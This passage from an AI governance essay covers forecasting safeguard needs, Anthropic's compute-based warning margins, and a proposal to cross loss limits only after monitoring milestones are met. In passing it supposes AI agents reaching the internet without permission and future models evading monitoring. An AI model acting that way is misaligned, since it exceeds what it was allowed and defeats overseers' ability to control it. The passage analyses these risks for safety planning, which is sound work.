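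Forecasts about particular safeguards would be easier to check and more useful to a planner. Forecasters could estimate, for example, how many hours an expert will need to break the biological filters on a company's next model, or how many of the company's agents will get onto the internet without permission in the next six months. The results would be known within months, and a run of bad forecasts would show that forecasters don't understand the trend well enough for anyone to plan around it.

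### Leaving a margin, or waiting

A developer that can't forecast well can start work on a safeguard before it seems necessary. Anthropic's first safety policy tried to ensure this early start by calling for tests that would give warning while a model still needed about six times as much computing power, adjusted for better training methods, to reach the dangerous level. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this margin, because its techniques couldn't predict such things confidently. It had used observation and rough estimates instead.

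Such a margin also gives less warning when progress speeds up. If this adjusted computing power grows tenfold a year, a factor of six gives about nine months' warning, just enough for the safeguard in the example. If it grows a hundredfold, the same factor gives less than five months. Setting the margin in months would avoid this, but would require forecasting the rate of progress.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a way to depend less on forecasts. Developers would agree on a series of limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, however long that took. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss figures, but said that pretraining loss has drawbacks as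 a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, so a company held at one level of loss would have a reason to do more of it. Lorica, citing Anthropic's response, adds that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train.

The losses of different companies' models are also hard to compare, because the companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data. The milestones need a measure of how well monitoring works that stays accurate for models stronger than any developers have tried it on. If the measure overstates how well monitoring works, every developer could keep its promise and cross the limit with monitoring that the next model can evade.
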